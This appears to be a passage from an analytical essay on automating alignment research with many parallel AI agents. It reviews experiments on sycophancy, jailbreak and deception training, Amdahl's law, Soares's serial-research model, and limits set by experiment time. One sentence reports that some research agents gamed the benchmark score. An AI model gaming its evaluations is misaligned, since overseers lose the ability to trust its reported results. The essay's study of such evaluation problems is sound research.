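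Progress also slowed within each run. On average, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in two longer runs, in which twelve agents worked for a week on ten failures at once. In the run that trained a 32-billion-parameter model, the best result came 15 hours before the end, and the next 41 submissions failed to beat it. In the run that trained a 72-billion-parameter model, the best result came 80 hours before the end, and the next 112 submissions failed to beat it.

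Each agent in these runs had eight Nvidia H100s, so a week's run had about 16,000 chip-hours available, 20 times what it would take to train all 1,601 methods in the main study. We can learn little about λ, the duplication parameter, from the slowdown because the number of agents stayed the same throughout. The slowdown looks more like an effect of φ, the difficulty parameter, though the agents may also have been approaching the best possible result.

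### Why the two studies disagree about variety

The April study found that different starting directions helped a great deal, while the August study found no benefit. Chen and colleagues ran three kinds of team on jailbreaks, seven times each. The agents were given no idea, all five were given the same human idea, or each was given a different one. The unguided teams finished highest, although the differences were within the margin of error. Across seven failures, 30 runs that started from a single human idea also performed about as well as 30 that did not.

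The most likely explanation is that the variety didn't last. Jailbreak teams that started with five different ideas had an entropy of 1.9 bits at first, out of a possible 3, compared with 1.5 for teams that started with a shared idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per agent. By the second half of the run, entropy had fallen to about 0.4 bits in all three kinds of team. The nine agents in the April study kept their variety, so the two experiments tested different things.

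The instructions also differed. The April agents received a vague direction and had to come up with their own ideas, while the August agents received a complete method and had to implement it faithfully before trying anything else. The August approach is closer to the pool of prewritten ideas that had worked badly in the April study's development runs.

How much agents gain from spreading out also depends on whether the obvious approach is a good one. On the weak-to-strong problem, the unguided agents converged on self-training, but other methods worked better. On jailbreaks, the agents started from a survey of published methods and switched to a better family when they found one, so they may have had less to gain from spreading out.

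Chance could explain part of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues ran one team of nine in each condition, so although the gap between the two teams was large, it is unclear how much of it was luck. The August comparison had seven runs of each kind, so it is better evidence, but only about how different starting ideas affect a team that can soon abandon them.

Chen and colleagues also tried forcing novelty throughout a run by having a judge model reject any proposal it rated too predictable. This raised the best score on sycophancy from 23% to 34% but left the score on power seeking at 41%. In the Petri audit, however, the novel method was much safer on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

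Outside alignment, *AReaL-RSI* (2026) describes agents that share their findings while each has a specialized role. In tests on speeding up programs for graphics chips, their programs ran 1.9% to 27.5% faster, measured by latency, than those of agents searching independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% faster than those of agents that shared findings without specialized roles. Deliberate variety probably helps when it lasts for most of the run and when the approach that every copy would choose first isn't the best one, though a developer often won't know in advance whether the second condition holds.

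### What sharing results adds

To test how much shared findings help, Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a team of five agents working on sycophancy, so the agents could no longer see each other's results. The team's best score after 150 methods was 17.1%, compared with 23.3% for the team with the forum.

That would be a substantial loss, but each figure comes from one run. In the same tests, a team without internet access but with the literature survey scored 29.4%. Taken at face value, removing internet access helped about as much as removing the forum hurt. Chen and colleagues report that repeated runs differed by more than these gaps, and call the result suggestive.

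How agents share findings may also matter. Wen and colleagues compared three sharing systems during development and got the best performance by copying every finding into each agent's own workspace. With the full record, agents came across useful findings that they would not have thought to look for with only a search tool.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports less benefit from communication on programming and AI engineering tasks. On one task, agents that communicated scored 13% higher than the same number of agents working separately at the same cost. On another, they scored slightly lower. Progress levelled off in both cases.

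### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

Chen and colleagues tried a small version of Leike's plan to have AI models do the research needed to align their successors, using Claude Sonnet 5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Epoch AI's index of general capability rates Opus 4.8 slightly higher than Sonnet 5, at 158 to 156. The early version had some initial training on alignment-related data, but not most of the alignment training that Anthropic gives its released models.

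Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. It worked on all ten failures together, and the researchers rejected any attempt that made one of them significantly worse. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It used about 2,400 training examples, while published recipes for open models have used 300,000 to 1.4 million human or synthetic comparisons.

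This looks much better than the failed transfer to Sonnet 4, probably in part because Sonnet 5 searched for a solution on the large model itself, so there was nothing to transfer. But each attempt is then closer to a near-frontier experiment, which uses far more chips than a half-hour run on a small model.

The 65% also calls for more caution than the results on small models. In the main experiments, the agents developed their methods against other benchmarks, and Petri was an independent check. For the 65% result, Sonnet 5 optimized the Petri score directly, and the researchers reported its best attempt on that same measure. They measured only the ten failures and did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

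### Tasks that a program can score

All these experiments used outcome-gradable tasks, which allowed a team to test 150 methods in two days. Such a task needs a score that a computer can calculate quickly. Improving that score must also improve what researchers care about, which is a harder requirement to meet.

Chen and colleagues had three teams of eight agents work on jailbreaks, each team with a single benchmark to improve. All three succeeded on their own benchmark, and on two of them the typical agent's best method closed 69% and 79% of the gap. But when the researchers tested the winning methods on three related measures that each team had not seen, the average change was close to zero. Using several benchmarks at once gave much better results, though somebody has to find or build them.

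Even when methods were scored on several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods for deception by benchmark score and audited four of them with Petri, where lower scores are safer. The untrained model scored 7.5 on the audit, a method from the bottom of the ranking 8.1, one from the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5, and the winner 2.1. On both problems, nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking.

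A larger team of parallel copies would probably find methods with higher benchmark scores, but if the audit is right, the improvement may bring little extra safety. Chen and colleagues leave this as an open question because four methods on each of two failures are too few to settle it. Benchmark scores may stop reflecting greater safety above some limit. The small models may have been about as safe as 30 minutes of training could make them. Or safety may keep improving as scores rise, but too slowly for the audit to detect.

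Some agents in both studies gamed the score, and the researchers excluded the results that they caught.

Chen and colleagues give two examples of alignment problems that are much harder to score: supervising a system more capable than its supervisors, and finding out what a model knows but does not report. New kinds of failure, and failures that were too rare to measure in weaker models, also have no benchmark. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can safely optimize.

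Anthropic also hopes that progress on the weak-to-strong problem will widen the set of tasks that agents can work on. It suggests that if a weak supervisor could reliably train a stronger model, researchers could use the same methods to train agents to judge less clear-cut work, such as the quality of a research plan. The failed test on Sonnet 4 means this is still some way off.

### Experiments that vary the number of agents

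Chen and colleagues used teams of five, eight and twelve agents, but the teams also had different tasks, models and amounts of computing power. The April study always used nine agents. So neither study measures returns to scale, and λ can't be calculated from them.

A few recent studies outside alignment do compare team sizes:

- In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, four agents working separately beat one agent on three of four tasks, by 21% on a programming-contest problem. On the fourth, which involved improving the training of a small language model, they brought no gain. That task is probably the closest of the four to alignment research.
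- *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) had agents write a program for a simulated robot that makes toast. Two copies of OpenAI's Codex took 9.2 hours to use the same number of practice attempts that one copy used in 14.2 hours, and their programs scored about the same. Four copies of Claude Code scored 92.2 after 4.9 hours, while one copy with a larger budget scored 63.3 after 13.7 hours.
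- *AutoScientists* (2026) compares teams of 2, 4 and 14 agents with a standard team of nine, on machine-learning and biomedical tasks. In a separate test on training a small language model, its team and a single-agent system each ran 100 experiments from a starting point that the team had already optimized. The team found seven further improvements and the single agent found none.

In the Codex result, going from one agent to two gave a speed-up of 1.5, which would correspond to a λ of about 0.6. This comes from a single task, so it is very weak evidence about how thousands of agents would perform. The *AutoScientists* test suggests that a well-organized team can get more from each experiment than a single agent does, at least on a problem where the easy gains have already been made.

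Researchers could measure λ for an alignment task by giving the weak-to-strong problem to teams of 1, 3, 9 and 27 agents, with five runs per team size and 800 agent-hours per run. At the April study's prices, the 20 runs would cost about $360,000. If λ were 1, every team would make the same progress, but the single agent would take 33 days and the 27 agents would take 30 hours. If λ were 0.5, the 27 agents would make only about a fifth as much progress as the single agent. The April study's nine agents nearly reached the maximum PGR of 1, so researchers would need a harder version of the problem to tell the larger teams apart.

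## Research steps that cannot be done at the same time

Copies that never repeat each other's work can still have to wait for each other. Nobody can analyse an experiment before it has run, and researchers often need the analysis to decide what to try next. Programmers face the same problem when they divide a program among many processors, and their method for calculating the maximum speed-up also works for research.

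### Work, span and Amdahl's law

The calculation needs two quantities. The *work* is how long one worker would take to do everything alone. The *span*, or serial depth, is how long the longest chain of steps takes when each step needs the result of the one before. This is how long the project would take with unlimited workers.

Suppose a project consists of 100 week-long experiments, and the longest chain in which each experiment depends on the one before contains ten. The project's work, the total time one worker would need, is 100 weeks. Its span, the time the longest chain takes, is ten weeks. Xuhao Chen explains in *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops* (2025) that *N* workers need at least the work divided by *N*, and that no number of workers can finish in less than the span. The greatest possible speed-up is therefore the work divided by the span, which here is ten.

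Amarasinghe, Leiserson and Ragan-Kelley (2021), in *Homework 5*, a problem set for an MIT course, also give an upper limit on the time:

time with N workers ≤ (work − span)/N + span

This holds as long as nobody sits idle while a step is ready to start. Whenever some workers have nothing to do, the others must already be working on every ready step, including the next one in the longest remaining chain. That chain keeps getting shorter, so the periods when anyone is idle add up to at most the span, and everyone is busy the rest of the time. The project above would take ten workers between 10 and 19 weeks, and a thousand workers between 10 and 10.1 weeks.

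Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the speed-up directly:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here *s* is the share of the work that has to happen one step at a time. If *s* is 10%, as in an example from the University of Washington's *Parallel Algorithm Analysis*, the speed-up cannot exceed ten, however many workers there are. With a thousand workers, the speed-up is 9.9 if *s* is 10% and 91 if *s* is 1%. A thousand copies could make research 500 times as fast only if at most 0.1% of the work were serial.

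Dividing the upper limit above by the work gives the same formula, with *s* equal to span/work. Amdahl's law assumes that everyone else waits during the serial part, so a team that can do other things in the meantime may finish sooner.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people who work with AI agents, with *s* as the part of a task that is new and needs human thought. It also uses Gustafson's law (1988), under which extra agents take on more problems in the same time instead of finishing one problem sooner. This describes a laboratory that assigns a team of copies to each of a hundred separate alignment problems.

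### A thousand person-years with a 25-year floor

In 2022 Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment non-profit, published a simplified model of the whole field. He supposed that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would take 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are split into 180 pieces of five years each, and the other 100 into four pieces of 25 years each. Extra people can't speed up any of the four 25-year pieces.

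The work is 1,000 years and the span is 25 years, so the greatest possible speed-up is 40. Forty workers are enough to reach that limit. Four of them take one long piece each, the other 36 split the 180 short pieces, five each, and everyone finishes after 25 years. A 41st worker could take over some of the short pieces, but the project would still end when the long ones do.

| Workers | Years needed | Speed-up |
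| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 50 | 20 |
| 40 | 25 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 40 |

These are the times for the best schedules. For 40 workers the upper limit is 975/40 + 25 = 49.4 years, and a badly ordered project can come close to it. If all 40 start with short pieces, nobody begins a long piece until year 20, and the project ends in year 45. Amdahl's law with *s* = 2.5% also gives 49.4 years, because it assumes that nobody can do a short piece during a long one.

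Soares thought that work on the short pieces would in practice waste a lot of labour. In his more realistic version, 1,800 people work for ten years and 10% of them do the job correctly half the time, so 18,000 person-years of labour produce 900 person-years of correct work. AI copies could easily supply that much labour, but 10,000 copies working at human speed would finish the short pieces in five years, and the long ones would take another 20. Copies that also thought ten times as fast could cut the minimum time from 25 years to two and a half, if the long pieces consisted only of thinking.

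Scott Alexander has asked how resistant alignment would be to 10,000 AI copies working for a hundred years, as the copies experience them. They would do a million years of work in total, including up to a hundred years of steps that must be done one after another. On Soares's numbers, that is a thousand times the labour the problem needs and four times the serial time, so the copies would succeed.

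Soares made up his numbers to illustrate the point. His conclusion about extra workers depends almost entirely on the 25-year figure.

### When each answer decides the next question

Some searches are hard to split up because each result determines where to look next. Suppose a model started to deceive its users during a training run of a million steps, and its developer saved a version after every step. A researcher can test the version from the middle of the run. If that version deceives users, the change happened by then, and otherwise it happened later. Each test halves the number of candidates, so 20 tests find the step, since 2^20 is just over a million.

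More researchers can help by running several tests at once. Nine tests split the run into ten parts and show which part contains the change, so each round cuts the candidates by a factor of ten. Six rounds are then enough for up to a million candidates. With 999 tests per round, two rounds are enough.

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
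| 9 | 6 | 54 | 3.3 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 | 10 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 | 20 |

Snir (1985) showed in *On Parallel Searching* that *p* searchers can speed up a comparison-based search of an ordered list by a factor of at most log₂(*p* + 1). Even this requires all searchers to be able to read the result of each round at the same time. If only one searcher can read a result at a time, passing it on cancels practically all of the gain.

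The extra tests answer questions that may never come up. To be ready for every possible result of the next ten halvings, a team has to run 1,023 tests, while one researcher running them in sequence would need only ten. Each further step the team wants to prepare for doubles the number of tests. A developer with thousands of copies might well accept this, but the 1,023 tests would cover only ten steps.

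The number of rounds a search needs also depends on what a single test can do. Suppose the deception comes from one bad example among a million in the training data, and researchers can retrain the model on any selection of the examples. They number the examples in binary, which takes 20 digits. The first run leaves out every example whose first digit is 1, the second leaves out every example whose second digit is 1, and so on. The deception disappears only in the runs that match a 1 in the bad example's number, so the results together identify it. All 20 runs can happen at the same time, which replaces 20 rounds with one and takes no more tests. Real failures usually have more than one cause and retraining gives noisy results, so the method would rarely work this well, but a problem can look serial only because nobody has thought of the right experiment.

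Theorists have studied how much a researcher loses by seeing results only in batches. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, considered a choice between several options with unknown average payoffs. The researcher has a fixed number of trials and loses something whenever a trial uses an option other than the best one. With a million trials, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the loss in the worst case is proportional to:

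- 1,000,000 if all the trials run in one batch
- 10,000 with two batches
- about 2,700 with three
- about 1,600 with four
- 1,000 if the researcher sees every result before the next trial.

Four rounds of feedback therefore work nearly as well as a million. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) finds that when the aim is only to identify the best option, the number of rounds an efficient search needs grows only logarithmically with the problem's difficulty.

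Other problems gain almost nothing from parallel tests. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, studied the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface with many dimensions, where each query returns the height at one point. They constructed layered surfaces on which a search must deal with each layer before its queries can reveal anything about the next. On these surfaces, making a huge number of queries in each round works no better than making one, until the number of rounds becomes very large. This is a worst-case result, and some important special cases do speed up, including functions that are sums of many parts, which are common in machine learning.

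Choosing and tuning known methods is probably like the problem with a fixed set of options. In Anthropic's August study, a team of five copies tested about 150 methods on each failure, or about 30 in a row per copy. Thirty copies could have tested the same number in five rounds, and the theory gives some reason to think they would have done nearly as well. Inventing a new concept is probably closer to the layered surface, because researchers may not be able to state the next question until they have answered the last one.

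### Long chains of thought and many short ones

The same contrast appears inside AI models. A language model reasons by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. A developer can use the same computing power to run one long chain, or to run many short ones and then take a vote among their answers or pick the best one.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, use Sudoku to illustrate the difference between problems that can be divided among processors and problems that must be solved serially. In an easy puzzle a solver can fill in many blanks independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on the others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. Liu and colleagues believe that serial problems include predicting how a large number of particles will move and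 collide, as well as much mathematical reasoning. Their argument relies on the widely held but unproved assumption that some problems one processor can solve efficiently do not divide well among many. They also note that a problem can be serial in its worst cases but easy to divide in most cases that people meet, and that a fast approximate answer may be good enough.

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a list of connections between points and asked which of two targets a starting point was connected to. In one version, the points form two separate paths of equal length. For this version, the paper proves, under a simplified account of how models reason, that a chain of thought that looks up fewer than about half the points on a path is right exactly half the time. A vote among a thousand such chains is also right only half the time.

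In another version, the path has a series of junctions with longer and shorter routes between them. The number of short chains needed for the vote to succeed grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Experiments with a small model and a leading open reasoning model matched the theory. Over part of the range, making up for a slightly shorter chain of thought took a very large number of extra chains.

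Results on more ordinary tasks are less extreme. *L1* (2025) reports that, for the same number of tokens, voting among several reasoning chains almost always did worse than using one longer chain, although voting improved some models by more than 10%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), voting helped only marginally on tasks that require a long series of steps without a mistake, though it competes well with longer thinking on mathematics and common-sense questions.

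Copies in a research team have an advantage over these separate chains because they can share notes. One copy can continue from where another stopped, so a team can complete a chain of reasoning too long for any one copy. This still takes as long as it would take one copy with a larger memory.

### Whether alignment theory is serial

Soares's toy model condenses a longer argument that some kinds of alignment research are more serial than others. He thinks research that depends on a theoretical understanding of minds, or on having the right concepts for thinking about them, is mostly serial. His examples are Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry on new foundations. He doubts that anyone could have done either without spending years rethinking the basic concepts. He thinks studying the behaviour of existing models is mostly parallel,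 because many people can observe a model at the same time.

Critics of Soares's essay pointed out that its serial examples all come from mathematics and theoretical physics. Engineering is easier to divide, and countries have greatly accelerated it in wartime. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb within about three years, partly by building several kinds of plant at the same time to make bomb material. But physicists had discovered nuclear fission before the project began. Soares's defenders replied that alignment hasn't reached that stage, because nobody yet knows how to do it even in principle. Once somebody does, they expect that many engineers could work on it in parallel. Successful crash programmes are also easier to remember than failed ones, such as Project Orion, which aimed to build a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions.

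Theory is probably less serial than the image of a lone genius suggests. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea for general relativity to the final equations, and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann helped him find the geometry he needed. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, an online discussion of Soares's argument, suggests taking every other task off a researcher's hands and hiring experts to answer questions the researcher would otherwise have to look up. AI copies could do much of this already. This help shortens the steps without removing any, and Soares guessed that it could make a leading researcher about twice as fast. Agents can also work on many parts of a proof at once if a computer can check each part, but someone first has to work out how to divide the proof.

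Observing models can't be done entirely in parallel either. Fixing an alignment failure involves repeatedly proposing a fix, running it and checking the result, as in Anthropic's August study. Work on sycophancy and jailbreaks can run side by side, but each needs several rounds, one after another. In interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, researchers may need to find a technique that works on a type of model before thousands of copies can apply it.

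Part of Soares's argument is about human lifetimes. He thinks technical fields often advance by building on slightly wrong concepts. A new generation learns enough from these concepts to see the problem clearly, and is young enough to replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, he argues, five years will not be enough for a field of any size.

This applies poorly to copies, which don't grow old or defend their reputations. A developer can give a fresh copy the full output of a failed research programme and ask it for a different approach the same afternoon. But all copies of a model have the same training, so the fresh copy may share the habits of thought that misled the old ones. Changing those habits could mean training a new model on new material, which can take months. Three rounds would still have to happen one after another, but they might then take a year or two instead of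 most of a century, plus the time to work out each set of concepts well enough to see where it fails.

### Researchers who do not "stack"

Soares adds a second reason why more people may not help. Researchers "stack" if a team four times as large finishes the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, the leading people in alignment don't stack, because each new one with a strong vision of the problem starts a new direction. He thinks Paul Christiano's research, for example, does little to speed up Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Soares has tried several times to get such people to lead research in the same direction, and failed. In a simplified version of this argument, every direction would succeed after 30 years of study, so pursuing a hundred at once would still take 30 years.

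The conclusion depends on the assumption that every direction takes the same time. Suppose instead that directions take 30 years on average, and that each is equally likely to succeed in any month, however long people have worked on it. The first of ten directions then succeeds after three years on average, and the first of a thousand after 11 days, which is implausible for a hard problem. It is more plausible that every direction also needs some minimum time. If that minimum is ten years and the average is still 30, the first of ten succeeds after about 12 years, and the first of a thousand after about ten years and a week. Trying more directions quickly brings the time close to the minimum, and after that it helps very little.

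Most research directions may also lead nowhere, in which case pursuing more of them raises the chance of success even if success comes no sooner. One contributor to the discussion on parallelizing theory proposed setting up a hundred or a thousand small teams, assuming about 1% would succeed. If their chances were independent, a hundred teams would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand would almost certainly have one. Copies of one model would do worse, because their attempts are not independent.

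Soares's experience may be only weak evidence about alignment in particular. Large software projects don't finish in a quarter of the time with four times the staff either, and good research leaders aren't always good managers. A contributor with experience in academia estimated that two competent researchers have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a similar view of a new problem and getting on well enough to make each other more productive. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, so on those odds the chance that at least one pair would work together this well is between 4% and 20%.

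This should be much easier for copies of the same model, because they start with the same view of a problem and any of them can continue from another's notes.

### Whether work on AI capabilities uses up serial time

Soares wrote the essay to answer researchers who make AI more capable as part of their alignment work and defend this by saying that it helps alignment more than capabilities. He replies using the toy model. If AGI is 26 years away, the long pieces of research, which take 25 years, can be finished with one year to spare. If somebody completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work but brings AGI forward by two years in doing so, only 24 years are left for the long pieces, which is one year too few.

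The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the long pieces can start today. Some steps may have to wait until there is a capable enough model to study. One reader of the essay observed that people can interpret little in small image-recognition networks but a good deal in much larger ones. If the longest chain of steps starts with a model that doesn't exist yet, building that model sooner brings both the start of the chain and the deadline closer. The time between them then depends on how fast developers advance after building it. Soares expects that time to be a handful of years at best.

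The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* disputes the forecast that AI will do most alignment research in a critical final period of 6 to 12 months. It argues that automated alignment research depends on institutions that people have to build first, and that more capable AI does not remove this obstacle. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, thinks the main constraint is turning vague concerns into precise questions and choosing which of them matter. He expects this to need human judgement until at least late 2027. If he is right, the longest chain of dependent steps runs through a few senior people, and extra AI copies shorten only the work between their decisions.

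Soares later told the podcast host Jon Bateman that the United States, China and other countries should band together to stop the development of superintelligence (Bateman and Soares, 2025, *Will AI Kill Us All?*). Such an agreement would gain far more serial time than any one researcher could by avoiding capabilities work.

Soares's model also bears on how much today's human alignment research will matter once large numbers of AI researchers arrive. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) contrasts two views of this. On the additive view, human research done today adds little compared with what the AI will produce. On the multiplicative view, each bit of understanding that people gain today makes the later AI labour several times more useful. In Soares's model, which view holds depends on which piece of the research a person works on.

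Suppose that 10,000 copies working at human speed become available in ten years and can take over unfinished work. If four people begin the four long pieces today, each piece has 15 years left when the copies arrive. The copies finish the long pieces and do the short ones at the same time, so the project ends 25 years from now. If the four people instead spend the ten years on short pieces, they complete eight of the 180, which the copies could have done alongside the rest. The copies then have to start the long pieces from the beginning, so the project ends 35 years from now.

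## Copies that think faster than people, and experiments that do not

Extra copies working at human speed cannot shorten any of the 25-year pieces in Soares's toy model, but faster copies can. A copy working 15 times as fast as a person, the pace Finnveden calculated for his groups of ten, would finish one of these pieces in 20 months. A copy working at 50 times human speed, as in the AI 2027 scenario for the end of 2027, would finish it in six months. Both figures hold only if the piece consists entirely of thinking.

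### How fast one copy works

Artificial Analysis' independent test results, *Claude Fable 5.1*, put that model's output at 55 to 69 tokens a second, depending on how much effort the user asks for. Artificial Analysis measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71. Both models came out in September 2026.

These figures are hard to turn into a multiple of human speed, because models often need far more tokens for a task than a person needs words. Epoch estimates that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second, so a copy writing 70 tokens a second produces text eight or nine times as fast as a person thinks. But in METR's tests, GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens for an hour of human work. A copy that needed as many would have to get through 28 to 280 tokens a second to keep pace with a person, so at 70 tokens a second it would work at between a quarter of human speed and two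 and a half times human speed. Working 24 hours a day instead of eight would triple this, to between 0.75 and 7.5 times a person's daily output.

This range is rough. Some of those tokens may be text the model read, which takes much less time than writing. But the calculation also leaves out the time a copy spends waiting for programs to run.

Chip makers advertise much higher speeds. Er (2026) reports in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* that the model runs at up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that the model runs at up to eight times the standard speed on Nvidia's chips. By the same calculation as before, 750 tokens a second gives between 8 and 80 times a person's daily output. Speeds of 15 and 50 times a person's both fall inside that range, though nobody has measured them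 on research tasks.

Generating text is itself serial, because a model calculates each token by passing numbers through its layers in order and needs that token before it can start on the next. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an older online essay, estimated that a typical model does about 200 large matrix multiplications in a row for each token. Each takes at least 100 microseconds if the chips are to work efficiently, which makes 20 milliseconds a token, or 50 tokens a second. Some services run 15 times faster than this, so it wasn't a hard limit. A developer can go faster by using its chips less efficiently or switching to different chips, but the extra speed costs more money.

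Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, or $80 for a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists a fast mode at twice the standard price. Suppliers guarantee lower speeds than they advertise. For example, OpenAI promises more than 80 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol in fast mode.

In fast mode, a copy that writes 2.5 times as many tokens an hour at twice the price per token costs five times as much per hour to run, so a fixed budget pays for a fifth as many copies. If only thinking takes time, progress is proportional to each copy's speed and to the number of copies raised to the power λ, the duplication parameter. Switching to fast mode therefore multiplies progress by 2.5/5^λ. At λ = 0.39, the value for Stockfish, this is about 1.3, so the smaller, faster team makes more progress. The two teams do equally well at λ =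 0.57. If copies never duplicated each other's work (λ = 1), the fast team would make half as much progress as the slower one.

### Waiting for experiments

Most alignment research involves experiments, and a training run doesn't finish sooner because the researcher thinks faster. Suppose a researcher spends three days of each week thinking and the other four waiting for an experiment to run. A copy that thinks 50 times as fast does the thinking in about an hour and a half, but it still waits four days for the experiment. The cycle takes 4.06 days instead of seven, so the research goes about 1.7 times as fast.

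| Thinking speed | Length of experiment | Length of cycle | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 days | 7 days | 1 |
| 15 | 4 days | 4.2 days | 1.7 |
| 50 | 4 days | 4.06 days | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 day | 4 days | 1.75 |
| 15 | 1 day | 1.2 days | 5.8 |
| 50 | 1 day | 1.06 days | 6.6 |

Redesigning the experiment to take one day instead of four saves about as much time as making the thinking 50 times faster. Doing both makes the work 6.6 times faster, which is more than twice the product of the separate gains. If experiments still take four days, going from 15 to 50 times human speed makes almost no difference, and a developer would do better to spend the money on shortening the experiments.

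Experiments can also take up most of the time in a long chain of work that is mostly thought at human speed. If experiments make up a tenth of a 25-year piece of work and run no faster than before, a copy that thinks 50 times as fast needs nearly three years to finish it. It would need six months if the experiments sped up as much as the thinking.

The AI researchers Forethought interviewed named the time experiments take as one possible bottleneck. They also thought that most of the cost of smaller experiments is the time to write the code, and that researchers remove most bugs at small scale before a larger run. Faster copies would help a lot with this work. The interviewees were less sure that several small experiments could replace a large one, because some new algorithms work only at large scale.

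Copies can also work while experiments run. At 50 times human speed, a four-day run gives a copy 200 days of thinking time, which it could use to reanalyse old results, write the code for the next experiment or prepare for each possible result. If this halved the number of experiments a project needed, the speed-up in the example would double to 3.4. Nobody knows how much extra thought improves the choice of experiments. The benefit probably shrinks with time, since a researcher who has already spent a month choosing an experiment is unlikely to learn much from a second month.

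A training run is slow partly because its steps must run one after another. At each step the model processes a batch of examples, and the training program uses the errors to adjust the weights. The next step has to wait for the adjusted weights. More chips can share the examples in a batch, and a larger batch gives a more accurate adjustment, which can reduce the number of steps. But beyond some batch size the extra accuracy hardly helps, and the chips have to exchange their results at every step. If a run has 100,000 steps, and each takes 20 milliseconds to pass a batch through the model and 40 to work back through it, the run takes 100 minutes, even with enough chips to process a batch of any size.

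Recent alignment experiments are much shorter than the training runs of leading models, which can take months. The runs on small models in Anthropic's August study took half an hour, and Claude Sonnet 5's attempts on the early Claude Opus 4.8 took a little more than an hour each, if it ran them in sequence. Chen and colleagues deliberately kept those attempts short by letting Sonnet 5 change only the training data.

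Even half an hour of training per method would soon limit the speed-up. Each agent in a five-agent team tested about 30 methods in up to 48 hours, or one every 1.6 hours. Training took 0.5 hours, leaving 1.1 for reading, writing, coding and scoring. If the rest of the work went eight times faster, each method would take about 0.64 hours, a 2.5-fold speed-up. Even if it took no time, the speed-up would be only 3.2-fold. For teams that stopped before 48 hours, training took a larger share of the time, so the possible gain is smaller.

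### Failures that take days to appear

Chen and colleagues warn that this kind of research may naturally slow down. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because training was short and the benchmarks never changed. Some harder failures may appear only when an agent has worked on a task for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. They expect alignment research to continue, but worry that it will improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

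An agent that tests 30 methods one after another spends 15 hours on training if each run takes half an hour. If each test instead takes three days of agent work, the 30 tests take 90 days. Tests could take even longer as models improve, since more capable models can work for longer without help. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 as able to run engineering work for days and to coordinate more than a thousand other agents. A short test of a single copy might miss a failure that depends on that many agents working together.

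Rare failures cause less delay than failures that develop slowly. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, a researcher needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. With enough chips, all 300 can run at once. But if the failure always takes three days to develop, the experiment will take at least three days, however many chips are available.

Faster serving helps because it speeds up the model under test as well as the researcher. If a model spends 80% of a three-day test generating text and the rest running programs and waiting for other systems, generating text eight times faster shortens the test to 0.9 days. Researchers could also save a long run at several points and start later tests from one of them, so they wouldn't have to wait for the agent to reach the stage where it misbehaves. But this works only for tests of how the agent behaves from that point on, because a new training method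 could change what it would have done earlier.

Some experiments need people. Testing whether debate helps human judges, for instance, means waiting for them to read and decide. Researchers can substitute a weaker model, as Burns and colleagues did for human supervisors, but they would have to check that the results also hold for people.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) uses a thought experiment to estimate how much AI research would speed up if AI did all of it. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute, equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year, but different amounts of time to use it.

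| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has replaced its staff with 200,000 AI copies, each as good as the best human researchers and 50 times as fast. The factor of 50 includes a factor of three from working round the clock, as well as gains from better coordination.

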